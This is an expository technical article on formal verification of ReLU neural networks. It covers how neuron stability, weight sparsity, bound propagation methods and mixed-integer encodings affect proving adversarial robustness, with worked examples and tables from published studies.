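# ReLU stability and weight sparsity in neural networks: whether stable neurons make verification tractable

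## The verification question and the argument from stable neurons

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, not only those tested. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), artificial neurons that are either on or off for a given input. Exact proofs about such networks can take impractically long, because a neuron may be on for some inputs in the set and off for others, and the proof has to cover both cases. One response is to train networks that are easier to verify. Two properties should help: ReLU stability, which means that many neurons stay on, or stay off, for every input in the set, and weight sparsity, which means that many weights are exactly zero.

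*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is an early example of why such proofs are useful. It studied 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and scores five possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Together the networks need less than 3 MB of memory and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad advisory between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead proved, for example, that certain networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course.

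Most work on stable neurons concerns a different property, the robustness of image classifiers to small changes in the image.

### ReLU networks, input regions and margins

A ReLU network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then outputs max(0, z): if z is positive the neuron is active and passes z on unchanged, and otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Write h₀ for the input x, and Wᵢ and bᵢ for the weights and biases of layer i. Then each hidden layer computes

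zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, followed by hᵢ = max(0, zᵢ).

The last layer outputs z without applying the ReLU. In a classifier, z contains one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, fit the same description as other layers, since each is equivalent to an ordinary layer with a particular pattern of weights.

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the network misclassifies, although it classifies the original correctly. To prove that none exists near an input x, one must define "slightly". The usual choice is to allow every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate, which gives a box around x. For a greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets each pixel independently become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. The box is convenient, but it only roughly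 captures which images look the same to a person, and a proof about the box doesn't cover inputs outside it.

Robustness then becomes a minimisation problem. Let y be the correct label and k any other label. The margin at x′ is the score of y minus the score of k:

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_k(x′).

A verifier looks for the smallest margin over all x′ in the region and all wrong labels k. If this minimum is positive, the network is robust at x; if it is negative, the x′ that attains it is an adversarial example. Current work on verification in general uses the same form. For example, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as showing that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a given set, where f can encode a margin or some other requirement. Each robustness proof covers the neighbourhood of one input, so a test set of 10,000 images poses 10,000 separate problems.

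### Exact and incomplete verifiers

Given enough time, an exact (or complete) verifier will either prove the property or find a counterexample for any such problem. An incomplete verifier gives up that guarantee to run faster. It replaces the set of outputs the network can produce over the input region with a larger set that is easier to handle. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the network is robust. Otherwise the verifier can't decide, because the wrong answer may be one the network can't produce over that region.

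Incomplete verifiers can greatly understate a network's robustness. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared exact and incomplete verifiers on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, using small digit classifiers that had not been trained to be robust. When they measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, the best guarantee from an incomplete verifier was less than half the true distance. However, *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, found that for general networks the exact methods and the tightest incomplete ones could handle only models of the size used for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images.

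In practice, time limits blur the distinction between exact and incomplete verifiers. In the field's annual competition, a problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tool earns ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. An exact verifier that reaches its time limit leaves the question open, as an incomplete one can, though given more time it can settle more problems.

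"Exact" also needs a small qualification, because the mathematics assumes real numbers but both the verifiers and the networks run on rounded computer arithmetic. Very near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network. The 2026 organisers accept a counterexample whose output misses the boundary by up to 0.0001, but they do not count it as refuting another tool's proof.

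### Three accuracies

Over a whole test set, researchers want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout the input region. This share is usually unknown, so they bound it from above and below.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that starts at a random point in the region, repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and moves back to the region whenever a step leaves it. PGD accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under this attack, is an upper bound on robustness because the attack may miss an adversarial example. The lower bound is provable adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that a verifier proves robust within its time limit, since the verifier may run out of time on other robust inputs.

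The gap between the upper bound from an attack and the lower bound from an incomplete verifier can be wide. Tjeng and colleagues examined a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, trained to withstand changes of up to ε = 0.4. Its accuracy under the PGD attack was 60.8%, but an earlier incomplete method could prove robustness for only 37.5% of the test images. Their exact verifier settled every image and found that the true figure was 51.0%. PGD did worst on images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the allowed region. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to appear robust under PGD when it is not.

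### Why ReLUs make the problem hard

Without its ReLUs, a network would be easy to verify. A chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the margin would have the form w·x′ + c for some fixed weights w and constant c. Minimising such a function over a region with flat sides is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even at large sizes. A classifier with ten labels needs nine of them, one per wrong label. For a box there is even a formula. Each coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, so the minimum is

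w·x + c − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

This formula is also used in practice. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, finds a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the box and then applies the formula to that function.

ReLUs make verification harder because each one can follow either of two linear rules. For example, a toy network might have a single input x, two hidden neurons with pre-activations x and −x, and a margin of max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 0.2. Around x = 0.5 with ε = 0.2, the input runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so the first neuron is always active and the second is always inactive. The margin is therefore x − 0.2, and its minimum of 0.1 completes the proof. Around x = 0.3 with ε = 0.4, the input runs from −0.1 to 0.7. Both neurons switch at zero,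 so no single linear formula covers the region. One has to treat positive and negative inputs separately, which reveals an adversarial example at x = 0, where the margin is −0.2.

Two neurons allow four on-off combinations, although in this example only two of them cover more than a single point. With n neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, and each is a separate linear problem. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, so each network has at most about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

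Verifiers rarely come near the ceiling, because they search selectively. The standard method is branch and bound. The verifier first computes a cheap lower bound on the margin and stops if the bound is positive. If not, it picks a neuron that might be on or off and splits the problem in two, with the neuron active in one half and inactive in the other (*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, 2026). It then repeats the process on each half. Katz and colleagues saw how much splitting affects running time when they gave Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, eight simple questions about the aircraft networks, with four hours for each. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the three it answered were those it could settle without splitting into cases.

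### The argument from stable neurons

If splitting makes verification slow, a network with fewer neurons to split on should be faster to verify. Tjeng and colleagues ended their 2017 paper by suggesting adding a term to the training objective that rewards neurons for being stable around each training input, and also pushing more of the weights to zero. Two of that paper's three authors took up the idea with new co-authors in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018). They called the approach co-design because it treats training and verification as one problem. They meant it to work with any training procedure and any exact verifier, and expected it to help incomplete verifiers too, since unstable neurons are the main source of over-approximation.

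The idea still appears in recent papers. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) lists training for stable neurons among the current ways to make verification scale, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) builds directly on the 2018 work.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A neuron that the verifier has proved stable costs it no case split.
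2. The unstable neurons that remain are what makes the problem hard.
3. Training can reduce their number at an acceptable cost in accuracy and true robustness.
4. The gain survives on networks of useful size.

A verifier doesn't need to split on a neuron it can prove stable, because the ReLU is linear throughout the region. If z is never negative there, max(0, z) is z, and if z is never positive, it is 0. In both cases the verifier can replace the neuron with a linear rule, as Reluplex did in 2017. But the verifier has to prove stability from calculated bounds on z, and when those are loose it may have to split on a neuron that never changes sign.

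The claim that unstable neurons are what makes a problem hard is a bigger step. Xiao and colleagues' intuition is that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which only 100 need splitting, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting. The maximum number of cases is 2¹⁰⁰ for the first network and 2²⁰⁰ for the second, but even 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, is far too many to enumerate. The difficulty therefore depends on how early the search can stop, and how well the number of unstable neurons predicts that is an empirical question.

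The premise about training is where a trade-off seems most likely. If no neuron ever switched for any input, the network would be a single linear function, which is trivial to verify but a poor classifier. A useful network needs neurons that stay fixed within the small box around each image but switch between images. Tjeng and colleagues describe robust training in general as a similar balance between local steadiness and global expressiveness, and Xiao and colleagues accept that pushing too hard for stability can lower both true and provable accuracy.

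The three accuracies can also move in different directions here. Suppose a hypothetical network is truly robust on 90% of inputs but a verifier can prove only 50%, and that retraining for stability changes these figures to 80% and 79%. Provable accuracy has risen sharply, but the network has become less robust. Whether that tradeoff is good depends on how much the user values a proof, but someone who saw only the provable accuracy would not know that robustness had fallen.

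Keeping the share of unstable neurons constant is not enough for verification to scale to larger networks. If 5% are unstable, a network with 300 neurons has 15 unstable ones and a network with 100,000 has 5,000. Training would have to reduce the share as networks grow, or verifiers would have to get much better at handling the unstable neurons that remain. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

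The claim about zero weights relies on a different mechanism. Exact verifiers spend much of their time solving linear programs, and a zero weight removes a term, and sometimes a whole variable, from these programs. Sparse weights could therefore make each case faster to solve, even if the number of cases stayed the same. This sparsity is a fixed property of the weights, unlike the number of active neurons, which varies from input to input.

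## When a neuron counts as stable, and how that is proved

A neuron is stable over an input region if its pre-activation z never changes sign there. It is stably active if z is never negative and stably inactive if z is never positive, so a neuron is still stable if z reaches zero without crossing it.

To prove stability, a verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on z that hold throughout the region. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is provably stable. If l < 0 < u, the verifier classifies it as unstable, even if z never changes sign. Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons "possibly unstable", which is more accurate than the usual "unstable".

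### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A neuron's stability depends only on the network and the region, but whether a verifier can prove it also depends on how the verifier computes the bounds l and u. Two verifiers can therefore report different numbers of unstable neurons for the same network and image. As long as the bounds are valid, a verifier never counts a neuron that switches within the region as stable, so it may overcount unstable neurons but never undercounts them.

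If two sampled inputs from the region give z opposite signs, the neuron is unstable, but even a million samples that all give the same sign don't prove it stable. Samples therefore put a lower limit on the number of unstable neurons and bounds put an upper limit on it, much as an attack and a verifier bracket the true robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues use samples in a step they call ReLU pruning, which counts how many training images activate each neuron. If fewer than 10% do, they replace the neuron with a constant zero, and if more than 90% do, they remove its ReLU and let z through unchanged. This produces a slightly different network in which those units are linear by construction, but it doesn't show that the original neurons were stable.

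A neuron can also be stable over the whole input domain, meaning every input the network might receive. Such a neuron never contributes any nonlinearity, and one can remove it from the network for good. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, define stability this way because they use a network as a stand-in for another function and search its entire domain for the minimum. This is a much stronger property than stability near one image, which is all that robustness proofs need, so percentages of stable neurons from the two settings are not comparable.

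Tjeng and colleagues verified an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1 using bounds computed either separately for the region around each image or once over all possible images. Reusing the bounds for all images cut the preparation time per image from 3.4 to 1.5 seconds, after an initial hour of computation. But the average time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the average number of subproblems in the search rose from about 2 to 650.

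### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest way to obtain l and u is interval arithmetic, which carries a range for every neuron forward through the network. Suppose the outputs of layer i−1 lie between p and q, coordinate by coordinate. Let Wᵢ⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries replaced by zero, and Wᵢ⁻ the same matrix with its positive entries replaced by zero. Then

lᵢ = Wᵢ⁺p + Wᵢ⁻q + bᵢ

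uᵢ = Wᵢ⁺q + Wᵢ⁻p + bᵢ.

The lower bound pairs positive weights with the smallest possible inputs and negative weights with the largest, and the upper bound does the reverse. After the ReLU, the outputs of layer i lie between max(0, lᵢ) and max(0, uᵢ). These bounds serve as p and q for the next layer. For the first layer, p and q are x − ε and x + ε.

In the first layer these bounds are exact, as Tjeng and colleagues note, because each pixel can vary independently of the others. Hidden neurons depend on the same pixels, so one neuron may be unable to reach its maximum while another is at its minimum. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence, so its bounds in later layers may not be exact.

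Xiao and colleagues illustrate the loss of precision with a single input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, whose pre-activations are x + 2 and −x + 2. The first ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 1 to 2, so both neurons are always active. The next layer adds their outputs. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum by [3, 5], although the sum is always (x + 2) + (−x + 2) = 4. The sum could reach 3 only if x were 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second.

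If the bias of the neuron that does the adding in the example is changed to −3.5, its pre-activation is always 0.5, so the neuron is stably active. But interval arithmetic only bounds the pre-activation between −0.5 and 1.5, so the verifier has to count the neuron as unstable.

This neuron's output h is always 0.5, but its computed range is 0 to 1.5, and the error carries into the next layer. If a neuron there has pre-activation 1 − h, its true value is also always 0.5, but its computed range is −0.5 to 1, so it is falsely counted as unstable too.

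Subtracting the two formulas shows how fast this can get worse. The width of a neuron's range is

uᵢ − lᵢ = |Wᵢ|(q − p),

where |Wᵢ| contains the absolute values of the weights. Positive and negative weights both add to the width, even where their effects on z would cancel. If the incoming weights of every neuron add up to 3 in absolute value and all neurons are active, the ranges become three times as wide at each layer, and about 59,000 times as wide after ten. Plate and colleagues found this kind of exponential growth in their networks. A wider range is more likely to include zero, so the later layers collect most of the falsely unstable neurons.

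Xiao and colleagues also describe an improved version. If a neuron is provably always active, its output equals its pre-activation, so the output can be written as a weighted sum of the previous layer and terms can be combined before taking ranges. In the example, the x and the −x cancel, and both bounds become 4. For a network with d layers, the improved version needs on the order of d² extra matrix multiplications, which slows training and uses more memory. It still uses the plain range for neurons it can't prove active, so those neurons don't contribute to the improvement.

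### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation extends the substitution to unstable neurons. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. It encloses the output of each unstable neuron between two straight lines:

a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for l ≤ z ≤ u,

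where a can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. For a stable neuron both lines coincide with the ReLU itself, so nothing is lost.

To bound a neuron's pre-activation from below, CROWN writes it as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's pre-activations, which are themselves weighted sums of the outputs of the layer before. CROWN substitutes those sums, collects terms, and repeats the process until only the input x′ remains. It then minimises this linear function over the box using the formula for linear margins. Because CROWN collects terms before minimising, many of them cancel, as in the improved interval method.

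The lines for each layer depend on that layer's l and u, so CROWN computes these bounds one layer at a time, from first to last, treating each hidden neuron as if it were the network's output. For m layers of n neurons each, the amount of computation grows as m²n³. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Any choice of the slope a gives valid bounds. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. But *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that lines that fit single neurons more tightly can sometimes lead to looser final bounds. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts the slopes by gradient steps on graphics processors to make the final bounds as tight as possible.

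### Solving an optimisation problem for each bound

A verifier can also find l and u by minimising and maximising z, subject to constraints that describe all the earlier layers. If the constraints are linear, each bound takes one linear program. The program confines each unstable neuron to a triangle, bounded above by the same line as in CROWN and below by both of the lines 0 and z, whereas CROWN uses only one lower line.

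Each neuron needs two linear programs, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. One of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 4,804 ReLUs, so it would need 9,608 programs for every test image. Verifiers save time by skipping neurons that a faster method has already proved stable. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) still describes the method as scaling badly with deep and large networks.

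The most computationally demanding option restores the on-off choice for every unstable neuron, which turns the linear program into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), where some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. If the solver finishes, the bounds are exact, so every neuron that is in fact stable can be proved stable. But computing each bound is a small verification problem. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) notes that computing such bounds is NP-hard, like verification itself. A verifier can stop the solver early and use the best bound found, which is valid but may be loose.

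A small example shows how all of these methods differ. Let x range from −1 to 2, and let two hidden neurons both output max(0, x). A neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other and adds 0.8. Its pre-activation is always 0.8, so it is stably active, but only some methods can prove this.

| Method | Bounds on the pre-activation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.2 to 2.8 | unstable |
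| Linear bound propagation, a = 1 | −0.2 to 1.8 | unstable |
| Linear bound propagation, a = 2/3 | 0.13 to 1.47 | stably active |
| One linear program per bound | 0.13 to 1.47 | stably active |
| One MILP per bound | 0.8 to 0.8 | stably active |

The slope rule of Zhang and colleagues picks a = 1 here, since 2 ≥ |−1|, so it misses the proof that a = 2/3 would give. The best slope and the linear program agree in this example, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) includes a proof that the two methods reach the same optimum when both start from the same bounds on the earlier layers and the slopes are optimal.

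In practice, optimised propagation can give tighter bounds than a linear program. Verifiers usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons with a fast method and keep them fixed in the linear program for the margin. Xu and colleagues instead tune the slopes for the hidden bounds and the final bound together, which shrinks the triangle relaxations. Using separate slopes for every bound would require a very large number of them, so *Beta-CROWN* shares slopes among the neurons of a layer.

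### What tighter bounds are worth

Plate and colleagues trained 1,080 small networks to imitate standard test functions of two variables, then bounded each neuron's input over the whole domain, first with interval arithmetic and then with linear programs. The linear programs roughly halved the average width of the ranges and raised the share of provably stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. On problems that Gurobi solved with both sets of bounds, the tighter bounds cut solving times to 0.57 of their previous level on average, but they barely increased the number of problems it could solve within five minutes.

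Moving from linear programs to MILPs seems to help less. Badilla and colleagues computed both kinds of bound for 96 MNIST networks and found them "remarkably similar", although the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. At worst, in a network with ten hidden layers, the linear program's bound was twice the exact bound from the MILP. In verification problems, linear programs gave the best overall results for the computation they required, while MILP bounds did best on the deepest networks. Badilla and colleagues suggest using crude bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and MILPs at the end. Plate and colleagues left MILP bounds out of their study because computing them soon takes more time than it saves later.

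Even linear programs take a lot of computation at scale. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) spent more than 22 CPU-years solving them exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The resulting guarantees were only slightly better than those from a method that needs less computation. They show that interval arithmetic, CROWN and the linear programs all replace each layer's activation functions separately with a simpler enclosure, and that all methods of this kind share a limit on how tight their bounds can be. Treating the network as a whole would avoid that limit, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that finding the tightest enclosure of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem.

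### How far interval arithmetic over-counts

Xiao and colleagues checked their two interval methods against the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on MNIST networks with three hidden layers. For each ε they used a control network and one trained with a penalty that encourages stability. All the counts agreed in the first layer, as they should. In the second, the improved method overcounted unstable neurons by at most 0.4% and the naive one by at most 1.7%. The overcounts were much larger in the third layer, for which the table gives the average number of unstable neurons per image and the excess over the verifier's count.

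| ε | Network | Verifier | Improved intervals | Naive intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | control | 31.7 | 43.4 (+36.8%) | 70.0 (+120.5%) |
| 0.1 | stability penalty | 14.7 | 19.0 (+29.4%) | 33.5 (+128.5%) |
| 0.2 | control | 37.9 | 48.9 (+28.9%) | 69.8 (+84.0%) |
| 0.2 | stability penalty | 24.1 | 28.4 (+18.1%) | 40.5 (+68.3%) |
| 0.3 | control | 40.7 | 46.0 (+12.9%) | 48.3 (+18.5%) |
| 0.3 | stability penalty | 28.6 | 31.2 (+8.9%) | 32.1 (+12.2%) |

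Xiao and colleagues summarise these results as an excess of up to 36.8% for the improved method, against 128.5% for the naive one, but the two figures come from different networks. The largest differences within a single network are 36.8% against 120.5%, and 29.4% against 128.5%.

The percentages also make the effect on the whole network look larger than it is, because the third layer has relatively few unstable neurons. Across all three layers of the ε = 0.1 control network, the naive method counts about 320 unstable neurons, 15% more than the verifier's 278. The improved method counts about 4% more than the verifier.

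Xiao and colleagues call the verifier's counts "exact", but by default it computes bounds with linear programs, not MILPs. It may therefore count some stable neurons as unstable, so the interval methods may overcount unstable neurons by more than the table shows. The networks are also shallow. Because the looseness of interval bounds compounds with depth, interval arithmetic would probably do worse in deeper networks unless training keeps the ranges narrow.

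### Why stability depends on ε

No neuron is simply stable or unstable, because the answer depends on the size of the region. A larger box contains every smaller box around the same image, so a neuron that is stable at ε = 0.2 is also stable at ε = 0.1, but not necessarily the other way round. For the first layer, the formula for minimising a linear function over a box gives the exact threshold. If z is the pre-activation at the original image and w₁ to wₙ are the neuron's weights, the neuron is stable as long as

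ε ≤ |z| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

and, if one ignores the limits on valid pixel values, unstable beyond that. With z = 0.6 and weights that add up to 4 in absolute value, it stays stable up to ε = 0.15.

Deeper layers have no such simple rule. In CROWN, ε affects the bounds directly, through the size of the box, and indirectly, because l and u determine the lines used to compute every later bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the largest ε they can certify, raising it after each success and lowering it after each failure.

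Tjeng and colleagues varied ε for three networks trained to be robust at ε = 0.1. In all three, the number of neurons they couldn't prove stable rose with ε. Two showed no sharp jump, but in the third, a convolutional network that Kolter and Wong had trained to minimise a proved bound on its worst-case error, the number jumped sharply once ε passed 0.102. In that network, at least, training had produced stability almost exactly up to the ε used in training, and a count taken at ε = 0.1 would be a poor guide to the count at ε = 0.11.

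## Writing a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

Once a verifier has bounds on every neuron, it can pass the problem to a general-purpose optimisation solver as a mixed-integer linear program. The weighted sums are already linear equations and the input region is a set of linear inequalities, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Zhou and colleagues call this formulation the root of many verification algorithms. Each stable neuron removes one 0-or-1 variable from the program.

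### The big-M encoding

Take a neuron with output h = max(0, z) and bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u is positive. Add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ z

h ≥ 0

h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

h ≤ u·a.

If a = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and z can't be negative because h can't be. This is the active case. The fourth inequality becomes h ≤ u, which excludes nothing.

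The neuron is inactive when a = 0. The fourth inequality then becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. The third becomes h ≤ z − l, which again excludes nothing because z − l is never negative. At z = 0, both values of a are allowed and both give h = 0.

Optimisation researchers call this a big-M encoding, where M is a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Here the constants are −l and u. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that a pair (z, h) satisfies the constraints for some a if and only if it lies on the ReLU's graph. Applying the encoding to each neuron therefore describes the whole network exactly.

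The proof assumes that the bounds are valid. Suppose z can reach 0.6 but the verifier uses u = 0.5. For an input with z = 0.55, the constraints would require h to be at least 0.55 and at most 0.5, so the program would exclude that input. If that input were an adversarial example, the solver would miss it and report a false proof. A bound that is too loose only slows the search.

The full program has variables for the input x′ and for the pre-activation and output of every neuron, plus one binary variable for each unstable neuron. A solver can minimise the margin for each wrong label in turn. Tjeng and colleagues instead have the solver search the region for any input at which the correct label scores lower than the highest-scoring wrong label. If no such input exists, the network is robust in that region.

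That version has to encode the largest of several scores, which takes one binary variable per score and a constraint that exactly one of them equals 1. If the upper bound on one label's score is below the lower bound on another's, the first label can never have the highest score, so the verifier can drop it. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, this eliminated an average of 6.57 labels per image.

### What is left of a stable neuron

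Suppose l is positive. Setting a = 0 would require z ≤ 0, which the bounds rule out, so a must be 1 and the four inequalities reduce to

h = z.

Suppose instead that u is negative. Setting a = 1 would require h to be at least 0 and at most u, which is impossible, so a must be 0 and what remains is

h = 0.

If l or u is exactly zero, both values of a may be possible at z = 0, but the same equation holds. In all these cases the verifier can leave out a and write a single linear equation, so the program has one binary variable for each neuron that the verifier could not prove stable.

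### The triangle relaxation

The requirement that a be 0 or 1 is hard to handle, so solvers first drop it and let a take any value between 0 and 1. The optimum of this linear relaxation is a lower bound on the true minimum margin.

To see what the relaxation allows, fix z and ask how large h can be. As a rises, the limit z − l(1 − a) falls and the limit u·a rises. The best choice of a is where they meet, at

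a = (z − l)/(u − l),

which gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the upper line that CROWN also uses. With h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The side along the horizontal axis has length −l and the height is u, so the area is

−l·u/2.

The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the neuron's true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −l·u/(u − l).

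For bounds of −1 and 1, the area and the largest error are both 0.5. For bounds of −0.01 and 1, the area is 0.005 and the largest error is about 0.01. Both neurons are unstable and need a binary variable, but the second adds almost nothing to the relaxation gap, and a count of unstable neurons doesn't reflect this difference. Tighter bounds on a neuron can therefore help even when they don't prove it stable. For example, halving both l and u cuts the area to a quarter.

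### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one margin to verify. The original input is (0.6, 0.4) and ε = 0.2, so x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The margin is

m = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + 0.15.

The hidden neurons are in the first layer, so interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on them.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Bounds | Status | In the program |
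|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | stably active | h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 |
| 2 | x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 to 0.6 | unstable | four inequalities and a binary variable a |
| 3 | 0.5 − x₁ − x₂ | −0.9 to −0.1 | stably inactive | h₃ = 0 |

At the original input the margin is 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.45, so the network classifies it correctly. The verifier has to show that the margin stays positive throughout the box.

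Interval arithmetic takes the worst value of each output separately. The smallest h₁ is 0.1, the largest h₂ is 0.6 and h₃ is 0, so

m ≥ 0.1 − 0.6 + 0 + 0.15 = −0.35.

This bound is negative, so it proves nothing. It is also loose, because it combines h₁ = 0.1 with h₂ = 0.6, and these require different values of x₁ (0.4 and 0.8).

The mixed-integer program keeps track of the inputs. Substituting the equations for the two stable neurons gives

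m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.35 − h₂,

and neuron 2 has to satisfy h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 0.2(1 − a) and h₂ ≤ 0.6a.

The solver starts with the relaxation. The upper edge of the triangle is h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15, so

m ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5.

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where the bound is −0.05. This is much better than −0.35, but still inconclusive. At that point the relaxed program sets a = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.3, whereas the network has h₂ = 0.2 and a margin of 0.05. The solver therefore has neither a proof nor an adversarial example, and it has to split on a.

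- With a = 1, neuron 2 is active and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. The margin becomes 2x₂ − 0.35, and its minimum is 0.05, at x₂ = 0.2.
- With a = 0, neuron 2 is inactive, h₂ = 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂. The margin becomes x₁ + x₂ − 0.35. Since x₂ must be at least as large as x₁, the minimum is 0.45, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4.

The true minimum is 0.05, so the network is robust on this region. Three neurons have eight on-off combinations, but two of the neurons are stable, which leaves only two combinations to check.

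### Tightening bounds only where it pays

The bounds l and u determine which neurons need a binary variable and how large the remaining triangles are, but good bounds take time to compute. Tjeng and colleagues reduce that time with progressive bounds tightening, which works because a ReLU's bounds need only limited precision. Once the computed u is at most 0, the neuron's output is 0, so tightening u from −0.1 to −5 would not change the encoding.

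For each neuron, the verifier tries its bounding methods in order of increasing cost:

1. Compute an upper bound on z, and keep it if it improves on the best so far. If it is at most 0, stop, because the neuron is stably inactive.
2. Compute a lower bound in the same way. If it is at least 0, stop, because the neuron is stably active.
3. Otherwise, repeat both steps with the next method.

Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and then linear programs. Neurons in the first layer never need a linear program, because interval arithmetic is already exact there. The procedure can include other methods, and Tjeng and colleagues suggest that one requiring more computation than interval arithmetic but less than a linear program could save more time.

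They tested this and two other design choices by removing each in turn. The task was to determine whether each MNIST test image was robust at ε = 0.1 for a small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs. Times are averages per image, and subproblems are the cases the solver explored in its search.

| Version of the verifier | Computing bounds | Solving | Total | Mean subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
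| Full | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs for every bound, without trying interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds not restricted to the input region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Progressive tightening roughly halves the total time. It skips only refinements that could not have improved the program, so it leaves the search unchanged, which is consistent with the identical number of subproblems.

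The restriction to the input region matters more, because bounds that hold for every possible image make the search much longer. The 58 seconds exclude the initial hour spent computing those bounds, but spread over 10,000 test images, that hour adds only about 0.4 seconds per image.

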